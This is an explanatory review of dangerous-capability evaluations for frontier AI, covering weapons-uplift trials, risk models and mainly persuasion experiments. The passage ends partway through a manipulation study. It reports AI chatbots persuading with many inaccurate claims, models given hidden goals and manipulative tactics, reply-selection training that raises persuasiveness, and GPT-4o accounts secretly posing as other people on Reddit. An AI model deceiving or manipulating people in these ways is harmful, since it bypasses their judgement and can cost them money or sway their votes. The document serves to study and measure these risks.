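# How well persuasion, weapons uplift and robot control are measured in frontier AI models

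## What these evaluations measure and how a score relates to risk

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Before a new one comes out, its developer usually tests it for dangerous capabilities, and government institutes and academics run their own tests. Persuasion, help with weapons and control of robots are three of the capabilities they test for.

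Persuasion is the power to change what people believe or do. A fraudster could use a persuasive model to hold thousands of private conversations with pensioners at once and persuade some of them to hand over their savings. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that people already misuse AI-generated content for scams and blackmail. The main worry about weapons is biological. Someone with a science degree who wants to hurt people might use a model's help to make a virus that they could not have made alone. Robot control covers drones, robot arms and walking machines. For example, a model could fly a drone into a crowd for someone who cannot fly one.

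Testing comes before release because release is hard to undo. A company that runs a model on its own computers can still tighten filters or cut off a user. Once it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can copy the model and train away its refusals, and nobody can recall it, as Zhang (2026) stresses in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Waiting for a model to cause harm before judging its risk would be worse still. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking a biological weapon.

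These tests are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, whether or not it would do it in ordinary use. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition from philosophy, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". It separates having a capability from showing it on a given occasion. Repeated success therefore establishes a capability, but failure may only mean that the testers used poor prompts, too few attempts or the wrong tools, which are all part of what evaluators call elicitation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

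Propensity is how often a model does something under given instructions, as distinct from whether it can. A model that can frighten people with invented facts might do so in one conversation in fifty when told to be helpful, and in most conversations when told to win the argument at any cost. For weapons, the propensity that matters is mostly how often the model refuses, and a determined user will try to lower that rate.

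### Kinds of evidence

An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Evaluators give the same tasks to many models and a program marks the answers, which makes it easy to compare models with one another and over time. Benchmarks are cheaper than other evaluations, but *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that running SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, costs thousands of dollars on some models. Benchmarks also don't involve a user, so a high score on virology questions doesn't show whether a novice would understand the answers or notice a wrong one.

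In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and question the model freely, following up whatever looks promising. They can find dangers that nobody thought to include in a benchmark. But specialists are scarce, and frequent exercises take a lot of resources, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, cited in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The result is usually a judgement that depends on who did the testing. A larger problem, according to Vaccaro, Song and colleagues in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), is that exercises tend to stop as soon as harmful content appears, and organisers rarely check what the same people could have done with a search engine.

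A controlled human trial supplies that comparison. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, typically allow both groups to use the internet, and compare how well they do. Because assignment is random, researchers can attribute any difference too large for chance to the model. Trials need participants and time, and Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that a large one can take months to plan, run and analyse. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 such studies, which ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Researchers also can't fully supervise participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, warns that people in the control group may use a commercial chatbot at home.

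A physical demonstration tests the act itself or a harmless substitute for it. For example, a novice might complete a laboratory procedure, or a model might steer a real robot across a room. One success proves that the result is possible but gives little idea of how often it would happen. Demonstrations are seldom repeated many times because each repetition needs equipment, materials and supervision.

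Researchers can combine the last two methods. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial on computers, which did not test manual skill, while *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes one at the laboratory bench. The bench trial was more realistic, but its protocols proved harder for novices than the pilot tests had suggested, which probably reduced the study's statistical power.

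### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Uplift is how much more successful a person is at a task with an AI model than with their other resources, usually the internet. Organizations use the term differently, however. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that RAND, a research institute, applies it to any gain in human performance, that the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) reserves it for harmful tasks, and that OpenAI has used it for the gain of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison.

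In a hypothetical trial with 100 people in each group, 4 succeed without AI and 8 succeed with it. The uplift is 4 percentage points when measured as a difference and a factor of 2 when measured as a ratio. If 40 and 44 people had succeeded instead, the difference would still be 4 points, but the ratio would be only 1.1.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio,

$$U = \frac{\text{success with AI}}{\text{success without AI}}$$

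partly because it has no units and so, they argue, allows comparison across tasks. That goes too far for some measures (a quality score from 1 to 10 has no true zero, so "twice the quality" means nothing definite), but it works for counts of people who succeed. A snag appears when nobody succeeds without AI, since the ratio is then infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. In a small trial the flag can go up by accident: if none of 20 people succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent.

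The invented trial is also too small to give a precise estimate. By the usual approximation, 4 successes out of 100 without the model and 8 out of 100 with it are compatible with a true difference of about −3 to +11 points and a true ratio of 0.6 to 6.4, so the model may have had no effect or may have multiplied the success rate by six. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and give fivefold uplift as an example. Detecting fivefold uplift from a baseline of 4 per cent takes about 100 people per group, while detecting a doubling takes about 900.

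The required size of a trial also depends on which error its designers consider worse. Vaccaro and colleagues think missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so they keep the usual significance level of 0.05. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a level of 0.005 for novel causal claims to guard against findings that later prove false, which raises the required size from 900 to nearly 1,400. The looser level seems better for decisions about safeguards, provided nobody reads a non-significant result as evidence of safety.

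Persuasion researchers mostly report the persuasive effect, which is the average change in attitude or behaviour that talking to the persuader causes, compared with a control group.

### From a score to a risk

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. For deliberate misuse, a simple expression is

$$R = N \times t \times p \times H$$

where *N* is the number of people with the basic means and the will to do the thing, *t* the share of them who try in a given year, *p* the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *H* the harm if it does.

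Suppose that *N* is 1,000, that 1 per cent of them try each year, and that a success kills 50 people. If *p* is 4 per cent, the expected toll is 20 deaths a year. If a model raises *p* to 8 per cent, the toll is 40. The ratio is appealing because doubling *p* doubles the risk if nothing else changes. Calculating the number of extra deaths requires the difference in *p* and all the other terms. If the share who try could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the extra toll could be anywhere from 2 to 200 deaths a year, and further testing of the model will not narrow that range. The other terms do not stay fixed either. If the better odds lead twice as many people to try, the toll is 80.

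Nearly all the evaluations above inform only *p*, and often only part of it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides making and using a biological weapon into ideation, design, acquisition, building, release and amplification, and a test may cover just one of these stages. If a plot has five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, it succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. A model that makes one step certain raises that to about 6 per cent, while a model that improves the odds of every step from 50 to 60 per cent raises it to nearly 8. A model with a very high score on a test of one step can therefore add less risk than a model that helps modestly with every step.

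Persuasion can pose a large risk even when each attempt is very unlikely to succeed, because one operator can use a model to hold a million conversations. If 1 in 100 works, 10,000 people are persuaded. An attacker with cheap drones can also keep trying. A model that succeeds on one flight in ten has about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in ten flights.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) concludes that capability results alone cannot express risk, and that developers have little guidance on how to use them in a wider risk model. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) is one of the few worked attempts, and estimates the chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic. Its model has six parameters: how many people are in each group, what share could make a virus, what share would still get caught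 or stopped, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would cause an epidemic, and how many people would die. In the main AI scenario, the share able to make a virus rises from about 1 to 11 per cent among science and engineering graduates, and from 20 to 40 per cent among biologists with a doctorate and laboratory experience. The increase among graduates affects the result more because Righetti counts some 20 million of them and only 150,000 biologists.

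Under these assumptions, the yearly probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and arrived at similar medians. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the starting risk is 0.02 to 1.4 per cent. The top of that range is 70 times the bottom, whereas AI raises the risk sevenfold. A trial could measure the share of graduates who can make a virus, but the scenario also assumes that the share who try doubles, and that assumption rests only on judgement.

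A single uplift figure is harder to interpret for states and other well-resourced groups. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that these groups may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but that even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms once they combine it with specialists and advanced laboratories.

### Construct and external validity

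A score informs even *p* only if two conditions hold. The first is construct validity, which means that the test measures the property it is named after. A multiple-choice test meant to measure skill at rescuing a failed experiment may instead measure memory of the literature. *Principles and Guidelines* describes two ways this happens in human trials. The outcome may cover only the part of the task that AI makes easier, or fluent, wordy answers may earn higher marks than the underlying work deserves.

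External validity is whether a result holds outside the conditions of the test. A result may not hold if the test used volunteers in place of terrorists or a simulated room in place of a street, and an opinion that someone reports minutes after a chat may be gone by election day. Researchers can't avoid this problem in dangerous fields, because ethics and law force them to use a safe proxy task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose first checking that a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks, with an R² (the share of variation it accounts for) above, for instance, 0.25. That is a modest threshold, since it leaves up to three quarters of the variation unexplained.

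### What tracking risk requires

To track risk, measurements must rank models correctly, determine the level of a capability precisely enough to set a threshold, and detect changes early enough for people to act.

Benchmarks are best at ranking models. The ranking fails when a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum, or when testers elicit one model's best performance but not another's. Even a perfect ranking doesn't show how large the risk is, such as whether the top model raises a novice's chance of success from 4 to 5 per cent or from 4 to 40.

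Establishing the level requires both human trials and a numerical threshold to compare their results with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes a developer for setting its threshold at "material uplift" without defining how much uplift is material. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which grew out of an attempt to run volunteers through a test protocol, concludes that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies because no go/no-go decision currently depends on the result. It recommends that the studies describe how AI changes what people do instead. Such descriptions are surely useful, but developers publish safety frameworks that tie stronger safeguards to capability thresholds, and a description cannot show which side of a threshold a model falls on.

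The human trials needed to establish how much uplift a model provides take months, and new models arrive faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using a regression to predict uplift from benchmark scores, and keeping human trials for spot checks and worrying forecasts. This might work between similar models. For a model far more capable than those in the data, which is the case that matters most, the regression would have to extrapolate, and the benchmarks may have saturated by then.

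The comparison group's performance also changes over time. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) considered it difficult to set credible baselines for biology and track change over time, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that ordinary search engines now contain AI. Suppose someone repeated the invented trial two years later and got 7 and 10 successes instead of 4 and 8. Uplift would have fallen from 4 points to 3, and from a factor of two to 1.4, even though people in both groups had become more likely to succeed.

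## Persuasion experiments with human participants

Unlike tests of help with weapons, persuasion tests can measure the effect directly, on thousands of people. But they use opinions about public policy as a proxy for the fraud and election campaigns that people worry about.

### An experiment, step by step

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, used roughly the same procedure as most recent studies. They recruited volunteers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each volunteer first rated three statements about a policy, such as keeping the monarchy or legalising assisted suicide, on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned the volunteer to either a persuader or a control conversation with ChatGPT-4o about something neutral. The two sides took turns typing messages, for at most ten turns, and the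 volunteer could stop after the second. Nobody told the volunteers whether they were talking to a person or an AI. At the end, the volunteers rated the same statements again.

The researchers calculate the persuasive effect by subtracting the control group's average final rating from that of the group that met the persuader, adjusting for initial ratings. If the average goes from 40 to 54 among people who met the persuader, and from 40 to 42 among people who had the neutral chat, the effect is 12 points. Without the control group, the researchers would have estimated it at 14 points.

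Researchers call these percentage points, which can be misleading. A 12-point effect is an average shift in people's ratings, not the share of people who changed sides. Everyone might have moved from 30 to 42 and still be opposed, or 24 people in 100 might have moved by 50 points while the rest didn't move. Some studies also count how many people express any support for the policy. In those counts, a 13-point effect means 13 more supporters per 100 people than in the control group. This is a net figure, since some people may have moved the other way.

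Another weakness of ratings is that someone who has just spent 15 minutes with a friendly, well-informed partner may move the slider a little out of politeness. The control group does not remove this effect, because people in a neutral chat have no such reason to move the slider.

### What makes a model more persuasive

The UK AI Security Institute and four universities ran the study that varied the most factors. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. They were more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, by 41 per cent for GPT-4o and 52 per cent for GPT-4.5. A test that uses only single messages will therefore understate how persuasive a chatbot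 can be.

To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave open models of very different sizes the same conversational training. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for the original training added about 1.8 points. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, the results were too noisy to show a relation between computing power and persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o, believed to be equal in size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained the March 2025 version differently from the August 2024 one. The researchers estimated that even a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points. An ordinary update can therefore make a model noticeably more persuasive without the growth in size that might prompt new tests.

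Training for persuasion also worked, at least on open models. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of the open models by 2.3 points. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, went from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. Training a model to imitate successful conversations gave no measurable gain. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points from the selection method, and the researchers suspect this is because their drafts are too similar for selection to make much difference.

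If a developer tests its open model as released and finds it a mediocre persuader, that result doesn't show how persuasive a moderately skilled group could make it. The researchers consider their own result a lower bound, because their method selected only among replies that followed the same instructions.

The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. Each conversation used one of eight randomly assigned strategies. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques well regarded by campaigners did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening without judgement and exchanging personal experiences. Personalisation, probably the feature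 that has worried the public most, added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1, even when the model knew the person's age, politics and reasons for their view.

Much of the persuasion seemed to come from factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions (75 per cent among the commercial models). The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use information, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

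Many of those claims were wrong. A model with web search rated 81 per cent of all claims in the study as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use information, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent. GPT-4.5 fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 in another. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

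These results don't show that falsehoods persuade better than truths. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary published on the same day as the article, suggests that a model asked for more and more facts runs out of reliable ones. In a direct test, the researchers told one model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive. But the test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. It doesn't show whether a model that invented its best evidence throughout would be more or less persuasive.

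### AI against human persuaders

An effect of 10 points is hard to judge without knowing what a person could achieve in the same chat. Until recently, AI and humans seemed to be about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference between the two, with averages only 0.02 standard deviations apart.

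That average combines studies whose results differed far more than chance would explain. Seven of the 12 comparisons involved a single written message, the format that suits a chatbot least. Some of the models were as old as GPT-3, and nearly half of all the participants came from one paper.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 5,198 Americans either talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about university fees for undocumented immigrants, watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for lower fees, or watched something unrelated. The chatbot and the teacher were equally persuasive. It made no difference whether the chatbot claimed to be human. In a second experiment, which covered three issues, a newer Claude was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, and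 on one measure it did slightly worse.

The parity may be largely due to how the researchers instructed the chatbot. Drawing on training materials for door-to-door canvassers, they told it to listen, show compassion and build rapport. A similar approach did worse than a plain instruction in the *Science* study. Their chatbot wrote 258 words in the median conversation of the first experiment, whereas AI in the 2026 experiments with human experts averaged 294 words per message. Chen and colleagues were testing a reasonable theory of persuasion, but their result probably understates how persuasive the model could be.

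*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) supports that reading but does not prove it. Its August 2025 experiment compared four models with short videos of human advocates, and this time included an instruction to persuade with information. The models raised the share of supporters by about 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for the human advocates.

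These comparisons with video don't show whether AI is better than a skilled person in conversation, because a video can't respond to the viewer. Hackenburg and colleagues set out to test that in 2026 with three groups of skilled persuaders. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, all semi-finalists or better at major international competitions, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The third group was 19 professional canvassers, who were paid £140 an hour and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers. Top prizes for the selected laypeople, debaters and canvassers were £1,000.

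| Human persuaders | Number | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, had an average effect of 12.9 points. The last row does not add up to 12.9 because the lead over the coached debaters comes from a separate estimate for that experiment, in which AI did slightly better. AI led on all ten issues, and its lead was largest among people who initially opposed the policy.

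The researchers also looked for individuals who could match the AI. They made 318 estimates for 275 people, and none exceeded the AI average. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. Because most persuaders held only about 8 to 25 conversations each, the researchers adjusted the estimates towards the group average, which could hide an unusually persuasive person. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly above AI, but chance alone should have produced about 16. In the first two experiments, more people dropped out of conversations with humans than with AI, which could have distorted the comparison, but the AI's lead remained in a check that allowed for this.

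Forty-three of the debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and looked up what it would have written at any point in their own old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so they may not have become more persuasive at all.

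To match the debaters, the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 51 words and made it wait about 92 seconds before each one. This cut its lead over the coached debaters from 4.1 points to zero, give or take 1.7. The number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and volunteers said the arguments were weaker and they learned less. Across all the human and AI conditions, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and humans was no longer significant.

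This is good evidence that AI wins by saying more, but it does not establish that facts alone are responsible, because the limit changed the length of the messages, the waiting time and the number of claims all at once. The claim counts also fit poorly with an explanation based on facts alone. The 54 per cent increase amounted to 1.6 claims, so the coached debaters must have made between four and five claims per conversation. The slowed AI made about 12 and did no better. Either the debaters' claims were better chosen, or something else in their messages made up the difference.

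The set-up favoured fast typists in other ways. The platform blocked copying and pasting to keep out text written by AI, although a real campaign worker could paste in prepared paragraphs. Human persuaders also could not start typing until their partner had replied. This matters less for judging risk than it may seem, since a chatbot on a real website would be just as fast. But the result may not extend fully to the telephone or the doorstep, where both sides can only talk at the speed of speech and AI would presumably lose part of its advantage.

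These experiments don't establish whether AI is becoming more persuasive over time. In the *Science* study, which ended in May 2025, models instructed to use information shifted opinion by 10.6 points. In the experiments against experts, which ran from October 2025 to May 2026, models with the same strategy shifted it by 12.9 points. But the later experiments typically had longer conversations, covered different issues, and measured attitude as an average of three ratings. Any of these changes could account for the difference of about two points. Measuring a trend would require repeating one fixed experiment with each generation of models, preferably with an older model in every round as a reference.

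### Money instead of opinions

Earlier work by Hackenburg and others had found that the conversations that change opinions most are not always the ones that get people to act, and that dense information was less effective at prompting political action. A test of attitudes might therefore rank persuaders wrongly when the goal is action, as it is for a fundraiser or a fraudster. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this with real money in their fourth experiment. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves. After the conversation, each volunteer received a £1 bonus and decided how much of it to give to Save the Children.

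The researchers revised the donation figures after first publishing them. In the version of June 2026, AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence over the control conversation and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence, which is the source of the claim that AI was nearly three times as effective. In the revised version, donations were 14.7 pence higher with AI. The size of AI's advantage over the canvassers is much less certain than its existence. Even in the June version, the 95 per cent interval for the canvassers ran from 0 to 12.8 pence, so with AI's result held fixed, AI could have been a third better than the canvassers or many times better.

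In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not generalise to real donations. The objection seems right, because the volunteers had received the pound as an extra minutes earlier and hadn't been counting on it. The experiment does show that AI's advantage isn't confined to slider ratings. This partly addresses the worry about politeness, though a person can also give 20 pence to be polite.

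### How long the effect lasts

In the *Science* study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Chen and colleagues found that about 57 per cent remained after five weeks on their five-point scale, and that the effect of the teacher's video faded at almost the same rate as the chatbot's. When they instead counted supporters of lower fees, the effect fell from about 13 points to about 5. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes experiments on voters in three countries in which part of the effect also lasted more than a month.

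In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest follow-up, inviting back everyone from their four experiments. The median gap since the conversation was ten months for the first two experiments and about five for the others. AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15 per cent of its original size. The effects of human persuaders had also faded substantially. Participants from the donation experiment received another pound, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave. The follow-up was not registered in advance, and people who respond after ten months may differ from those who don't, but a drop this large is unlikely to be an artefact.

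Changes in some beliefs may last longer than changes in others. Linch cites a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent, and the reduction was still present two months later. The study did not compare GPT-4 with a human persuader.

How much the fading matters depends on the harm. Someone who wants to shift public opinion on immigration needs the effect to last for years, or at least until polling day. A fraudster needs it to last only until the bank transfer goes through, so the immediate effect is the relevant measure for fraud, and fading at follow-up is little reassurance.

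### From paid volunteers to the public

The participants in these studies were paid volunteers. In the experiments against experts, they spent a median of 14 minutes reading and typing about one policy, and most people would stop sooner outside a study. AISI and the researchers name this difference as a main reason why effects outside the laboratory remain uncertain. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects that turning persuasive ability into real influence will be harder than the experiments may suggest.

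Ben Tappin, one of the lead researchers on the *Science* study, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that an average message with a very large audience will usually have a greater total effect than a highly persuasive message with a typical audience. The total effect is the number of people a message reaches multiplied by its effect on each of them. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

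Suppose that an organisation gets 5 per cent of a country's adults to hold one full conversation with its chatbot, and that the lasting effect is the measured 1.9 points. The average attitude in the whole population then moves by

$$0.05 \times 1.9 \approx 0.1 \text{ point}$$

on a scale of 100. Immediately after the conversations it would have moved by about 0.6. If the organisation replaced the AI with elite debaters, who managed 8.3 points against 12.9, the immediate movement would still be 0.4. If it doubled its audience, the movement would double. The laboratory result that has attracted the most attention, the lead over human experts, changes the total less than a factor that the laboratory holds constant.

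An average shift of a tenth of a point across a country is negligible, but the same number of conversations might matter if they were concentrated in a few closely contested districts. The calculation also leaves out a constraint that AI removes, which is that no campaign could find enough world-class debaters to talk to 5 per cent of a population.

#### What it costs

Chen and colleagues measured how much it costs to get people to talk to a chatbot. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting users to a conversation, and for $199.74 they got 55 conversations in which the user wrote at least one message. When they offered a dollar for taking part, they got 102 conversations for $264 in advertising and payments. On Prolific, a conversation cost $2.39. Assuming that 5 in 100 conversations would win someone over, the long-term result from their first experiment, they estimated a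 cost of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements.

The comparison depends more on an assumption about how much of each laboratory effect would survive in real life than on any of the data. The researchers asked 12 experts to estimate this for videos. The median answer was 14 per cent and the lowest was 1 per cent. The researchers used the lowest, but assumed that the chatbot's whole effect would survive. With the median answer, a video advertisement costs about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot even if the chatbot's effect survives in full. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their choices favour the chatbot, and a deliberately pessimistic estimate can be useful in a risk assessment. But because the comparison depends on those choices, the $48 figure is not good evidence that AI persuasion is already cheaper.

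The figures on reach are firmer. Of 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation, 73 (fewer than 1 in 100) wrote at least two messages. My 5 per cent would be generous by that standard. At that rate, advertising to 130 million American adults would produce roughly 1.1 million conversations and, on the same favourable assumption, 57,000 votes.

#### Repeated conversations

These sums assume that an AI system has to attract people to a single conversation. Millions of people already talk to chatbots every day, so a company that wanted its assistant to favour a position would not need to pay for an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues note that repeated conversations might sustain or compound the persuasive effect, but they leave this question to future research.

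A rough estimate of the effect of repeated conversations assumes that a person has one such conversation a month, that each adds the full 12.9 points, and that 40 per cent of the accumulated shift remains a month later. After several months, the shift would vary between about 21 points just after a conversation and 9 points just before the next. If 5 per cent of the population took part, the population average would move by between 0.4 and 1.1 points, several times the result for a single conversation.

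The assumption that every conversation works as well as the first is surely too strong, because a persuader runs out of new facts and the most easily persuaded listeners will already have changed their minds. The decay rule underestimates how long the effect lasts, since it would leave almost nothing after five months, when the follow-up still found 1.9 points. Trust could also grow with familiarity, as Chen and colleagues expect. An experiment that gave the same volunteers a conversation every month for half a year could settle much of this. Until someone runs it, single-session tests may understate the influence of an assistant that people use daily.

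#### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The Meta field trial measured only whether people would talk. Chen and colleagues estimated the effect on opinion from their survey experiments, although transcripts showed that people who came through Meta were less persuadable or less willing to engage than the Prolific volunteers.

Linch describes a more direct test, in which researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. The accounts apparently changed more minds than 98 per cent of human users did. Some posed as other people, including a rape victim, and the researchers abandoned the study after a public outcry. The participants were not paid volunteers and did not know they were in an experiment, so two of the usual objections don't apply. But they had asked strangers to change their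 minds, so the forum is hardly typical of public debate. The false identities also make it impossible to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of deception, which needs its own tests.

Overall, Linch places current AI somewhere between the average person and the average professional persuader, well below what the experiments suggest, because its visible effects on the world seem too small for anything better. AISI's December 2025 summary also reported little evidence of large-scale malicious persuasion by AI. But small visible effects are weaker evidence of modest ability than they appear. If the arithmetic on exposure is roughly right, even a persuader better than every debater in the experiments would move national opinion by only a fraction of a point, which is too small to detect in ordinary opinion polls with margins of error of two or three points.

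## Measuring manipulation and the willingness to attempt it

A chatbot could move someone's opinion by 12 points with good evidence or by frightening them with something it made up, and the persuasive effect would be the same. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to bypass that scrutiny.

Google DeepMind has tried to measure the method of influence separately from its effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) counts any influence meant to change beliefs or behaviour as persuasion. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about the goal, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves the other person free to weigh them. A manipulator deliberately weakens or bypasses the other person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or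 misrepresenting the facts.

Manipulation always does what the researchers call process harm, because it undermines someone's ability to decide for themselves. It does outcome harm only if it works and leaves the person worse off. Suppose a chatbot gets a smoker to quit by inventing a statistic about their children's health. The smoker is better off, so there is no outcome harm, but the chatbot has still bypassed their judgement.

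### The Gemini 3 Pro experiment

The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people recruited online. They ran nine studies, one for each combination of subject (public policy, finance or health) and country (the UK, the US or India). In each study, they randomly divided the participants into three groups of roughly equal size.

One group talked to a model instructed to push them towards a particular choice without revealing this goal, and to use specific manipulative tactics. Another group talked to a model that also had a hidden goal but was not instructed to manipulate, and was told not to invent information or deceive anyone. These conversations ran for at least five exchanges. Instead of using AI, the control group turned over cards that favoured one side, such as six arguments for letting the police use live facial recognition.

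The goal was hidden in both conversations, so neither counts as rational persuasion by the researchers' definition. The experiment allows a comparison of more manipulation with less, but it has no openly persuasive model as a baseline.

In the public policy studies, participants rated their support for a proposal from 0 to 100 before and after. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to invest a real £1 bonus in the mix they had chosen. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that worked within 20 minutes but left 30 per cent of users groggy and another that was slower and gentler. They could give up some of their bonus for a trial of the one they preferred. In both the finance and health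 studies, they could also ask to speak to an adviser. Amounts in the US and India were in local currency.

The researchers counted how many people's beliefs moved past a threshold, instead of reporting the average movement in points as most persuasion studies do. People who started on the opposite side from the model or cards had to cross the midpoint (a flipped belief). People who started neutral or on the same side had to move at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale (a strengthened belief). Someone who went from 49 to 51 could therefore count as a success, while someone who went from 60 to 79 would not.

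### Effects on beliefs and money

The study reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In finance, 327 people switched funds after talking to the model with instructions to manipulate and 175 did not, which gives odds of 1.87. In the card group, 153 switched and 282 did not, which gives odds of 0.54. The odds ratio divides one by the other:

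$$\frac{327/175}{153/282} \approx 3.44$$

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. The odds ratio was 3.44, but people in one group were 1.9 times as likely to switch as people in the other (65 per cent against 35 per cent). Odds ratios look more dramatic than ratios of percentages when the outcome is common, as it was here.

The table compares each model with the cards, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

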